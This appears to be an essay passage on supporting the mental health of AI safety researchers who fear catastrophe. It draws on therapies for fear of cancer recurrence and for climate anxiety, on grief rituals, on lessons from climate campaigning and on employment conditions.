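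An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe has probably spent years on the evidence. Going over it again in therapy may lead to the same conclusion, or turn the session into an argument about computing power. The researcher may also feel that the therapist is treating a considered judgement as a symptom. A journalist asked David Burns, who popularised cognitive behavioural therapy, about the fear of losing one's job to AI. He replied in Feeling Good's *#469 Ask David* (2025) that fear of a realistic danger is healthy and needs no treatment.

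Still, therapists shouldn't give up weighing evidence. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* argues that newcomers need help to "anti-catastrophise", because several of the scenarios that frighten them would be catastrophic only if many things went wrong. Greenberg thinks anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident. Many of the thoughts that trouble people in this field are also unrelated to extinction, such as "Everyone here is cleverer than me" and "I have no right to take Sunday off", and a therapist can examine these in the usual way. Imposter syndrome and guilt were each more common in the survey than anxiety, so ordinary therapy may suit many people better than the nature of their work suggests.

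For fears that survive this examination, the best evidence comes from people who have had cancer, whose disease really may return. Fisher, Byrne and colleagues (2019), in *Brief Metacognitive Therapy for Emotional Distress in Adult Cancer Survivors*, explain that testing negative thoughts against reality is of limited use when the thoughts are often accurate. They used metacognitive therapy, which works on people's beliefs about worrying, such as that it keeps them prepared or that they can't control it.

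A patient learns to notice the thought "What if it comes back?" without analysing it or pushing it away, a skill called detached mindfulness. She also practises putting off worry until a set time. If she can wait, she learns that worry is controllable. Of the 27 patients, 59 per cent had recovered by the end of treatment. The study had no control group, so some might have recovered without the treatment.

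*Conquer fear* (Butow, Bell and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar programme of five sessions, which adds exercises in moving attention away from the fear and a discussion of what patients want to do with their lives. Therapists also teach patients which symptoms could mean a recurrence and agree with them on how often to check, since some patients check too much and others avoid tests altogether. An AI researcher could make the same kind of agreement about how often to read the news.

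*Effect of Psychological Intervention on Fear of Cancer Recurrence* (Tauber, O'Toole and colleagues, 2019) reports that therapy reduced this fear by an average of 0.33 standard deviations relative to control groups, based on the 21 controlled trials that reported results just after treatment. The average was 0.42 for therapies that worked on processes such as worry and attention, and 0.24 for traditional therapies that focused on the content of thoughts. The trials did not randomly assign patients to one type or the other, so differences between the patients could explain part of the gap. Most control groups also got no time with a therapist, so some of the benefit may have come from having someone to talk to.

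Methods that address the content of a worry can work in another form. *Association Between Daily Worry, Pathological Worry, and Fear of Progression* describes a therapy in which cancer patients recount their worries vividly and work through the worst case. This is more like treating a phobia than debating probabilities. The therapy may be harder to adapt to AI safety, because patients can plan for an illness and their family's future, but nobody can plan for life after extinction.

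Researchers have also tested this kind of approach on fear about the climate. *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress* (Lindhe, Berg and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 60-person trial of ClimateCope, an eight-week online course that deliberately did not question how serious the crisis was. People who took the course ended up with less depression (0.87 standard deviations), stress (0.76) and distress about the climate (0.79) than those on a waiting list. One of them later said that "doomsday panic" had given way to "a sober concern".

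The two groups did not differ significantly in what they did for the climate. This matters because Rodriguez and others worry that being less afraid will make them work less. But if the 60 people were split evenly, the trial could easily have missed a difference of up to half a standard deviation in either direction. A larger trial should measure what people do as well as how they feel.

All these therapies aim at some form of acceptance, which people often mistake for giving up. Greenberg describes a patient who will probably die within a year but has some chance of surviving. The patient can stop insisting that this cannot be happening and still take every treatment. *From eco-affective narrowing to agency* makes a similar point using Morita therapy, a Japanese treatment in which people turn their attention from their symptoms to useful activity. They can start the activity while still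 afraid, and any relief is a by-product.

Burns also asks people who think they ought to be terrified to imagine a dial that controls how much fear they feel, and to choose a setting. When Greenberg put this to Rodriguez, she said she would turn hers far down, but not to zero.

Cancer survivors have some advantages over AI researchers. A doctor can give them a rough probability and a schedule of tests, and their jobs don't require them to think about the danger. An AI researcher would have to separate analysing a risk for work from worrying about it. But confidentiality should be less of an obstacle in therapies that focus on worry, because a client can practise postponing a worry without revealing what it is.

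### Grief for a loss that may not happen

In August 2019, Iceland held a funeral for Okjökull, its first glacier lost to climate change. According to *Beyond crisis and grief*, scientists, activists and politicians attended, and similar ceremonies have followed around the world. A plaque for the glacier tells future readers that only they know whether people did what was needed. The mourners agreed on what they had lost and expected that people would still be around to remember it.

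Human extinction through AI fits neither description. Experts disagree about whether it will happen, and nobody would be left to mourn if it did. A funeral held in 2026 would have been for nothing if extinction never happened. Worse, the funeral could encourage people to treat extinction as certain and stop trying to prevent it.

People sometimes grieve before a loss. *Ecological Grief as a Response to Environmental Change* repeats a definition of ecological grief that includes anticipated losses. However, *Animal ethical mourning* points out that most research on grief concerns the death, or predicted death, of someone close. A family at a hospice usually knows roughly what is coming and when. A family would struggle to mourn together if only one member expected the end of the world.

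Joanna Macy's workshops are a better model for AI safety than a funeral, because the nuclear war her participants feared was uncertain, as an AI catastrophe is. They voiced their fear and then planned how to respond. The essay *Beyond ecological grief* likewise argues that people should not be shielded from grief over the climate, because its author sees that grief as a measure of love. But nobody has tested Macy's method properly.

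Mourning suits the smaller losses that have already happened. Someone may have given up a career in medicine to work on AI, lost a friend in a quarrel over it, or decided against having children. Rodriguez said that after she decided to become a mother, she had to grieve for the part of herself that wanted to work 80 hours a week. People can talk about a definite loss like this with a friend or therapist without agreeing about the future of AI.

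### Climate lessons or ordinary good employment

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a climate campaigner, offers five lessons for AI safety. It argues that climate campaigners turned the 1.5°C warming limit into a cliff edge, treated adaptation as surrender, misjudged China, relied on facts and fear to persuade people, and expected too much from a crisis. The lessons are mainly about strategy, but some also apply to coping.

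In climate science, 1.5°C was never a single point of no return. When 2024 became the first full year above it, the climate movement had to explain that it had not lost. The essay describes a similar fixation on the date when AI will match people at most tasks. A researcher who believes that everything will be decided by 2028 may find it hard to carry on in 2029, even if there is still plenty to do.

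The campaigner also thinks that constant talk of doom led the public into denial and helplessness. The essay cites no study for this, but if this is right, a team that talks about doom all day may react the same way. The essay also cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 per cent of people were concerned about job losses and only 27 per cent about AI escaping human control. A lonely researcher may therefore find it easier to start a conversation about AI by asking relatives about their jobs.

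Taking adaptation seriously would also give people more work they can finish, such as helping a hospital prepare for an AI-assisted cyberattack. People who don't expect one alarming incident to change everything will be less disappointed. After the Hugging Face break-in, the campaigner saw shock give way to excuses and then to other news, as happens after many floods and heatwaves.

The essay acknowledges limits to the comparison. A handful of companies build the most advanced AI, while billions of people burn fossil fuels. AI may also bring large benefits, such as a cure for cancer, which makes restraint harder to argue for than it is with coal. These possible benefits make it easier for someone at an AI company to believe that the work is good, and harder to be sure that this belief is an excuse.

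Bene's view implies that people in AI safety need ordinary good employment conditions more than they need grief work borrowed from other fields. Another commenter on the forum replied that universities have known about their mental health crisis for decades without solving it, so they have no established remedies to offer. On this view, support should always suit the setting, and people who face a possible catastrophe deserve support designed for them. Bene conceded that universities have done badly but answered that researchers have at least studied what universities tried.

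Bene has the better case on where to start. The commenter is right about universities, but the trials of shorter shifts and better teamwork came from hospitals and clinics. Climate psychology offers less guidance on jobs. *A Scoping Review of Interventions for the Treatment of Eco-Anxiety* sorts its recommendations into five themes: inner resilience, groups, taking action, time in nature, and therapists' own preparation. None covers working conditions, which is understandable in advice for therapists but doesn't help employers.

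Cost is another reason to start with jobs. *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* gives a rough guess of about $300,000 for therapy within fellowships, support inside organisations and free services for everyone else. Spread over the 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships expected in 2026 alone, that is $120 to $150 each, which might buy one session of therapy. Deciding on extensions a month earlier would cost very little and reach every fellow.

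Tailored help is still useful, particularly for people who remain afraid even when their contract is secure. Clients don't have to explain the basic arguments about AI to a therapist who already knows them, and red-teamers have needs that a better contract won't meet.

Good working conditions could also make staff less willing to voice moral doubts at the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. Livermore's scientists had good conditions, and most of them kept any such doubts to themselves. An AI company that looks after its safety staff equally well should also give them a protected way to say that the work ought to stop.
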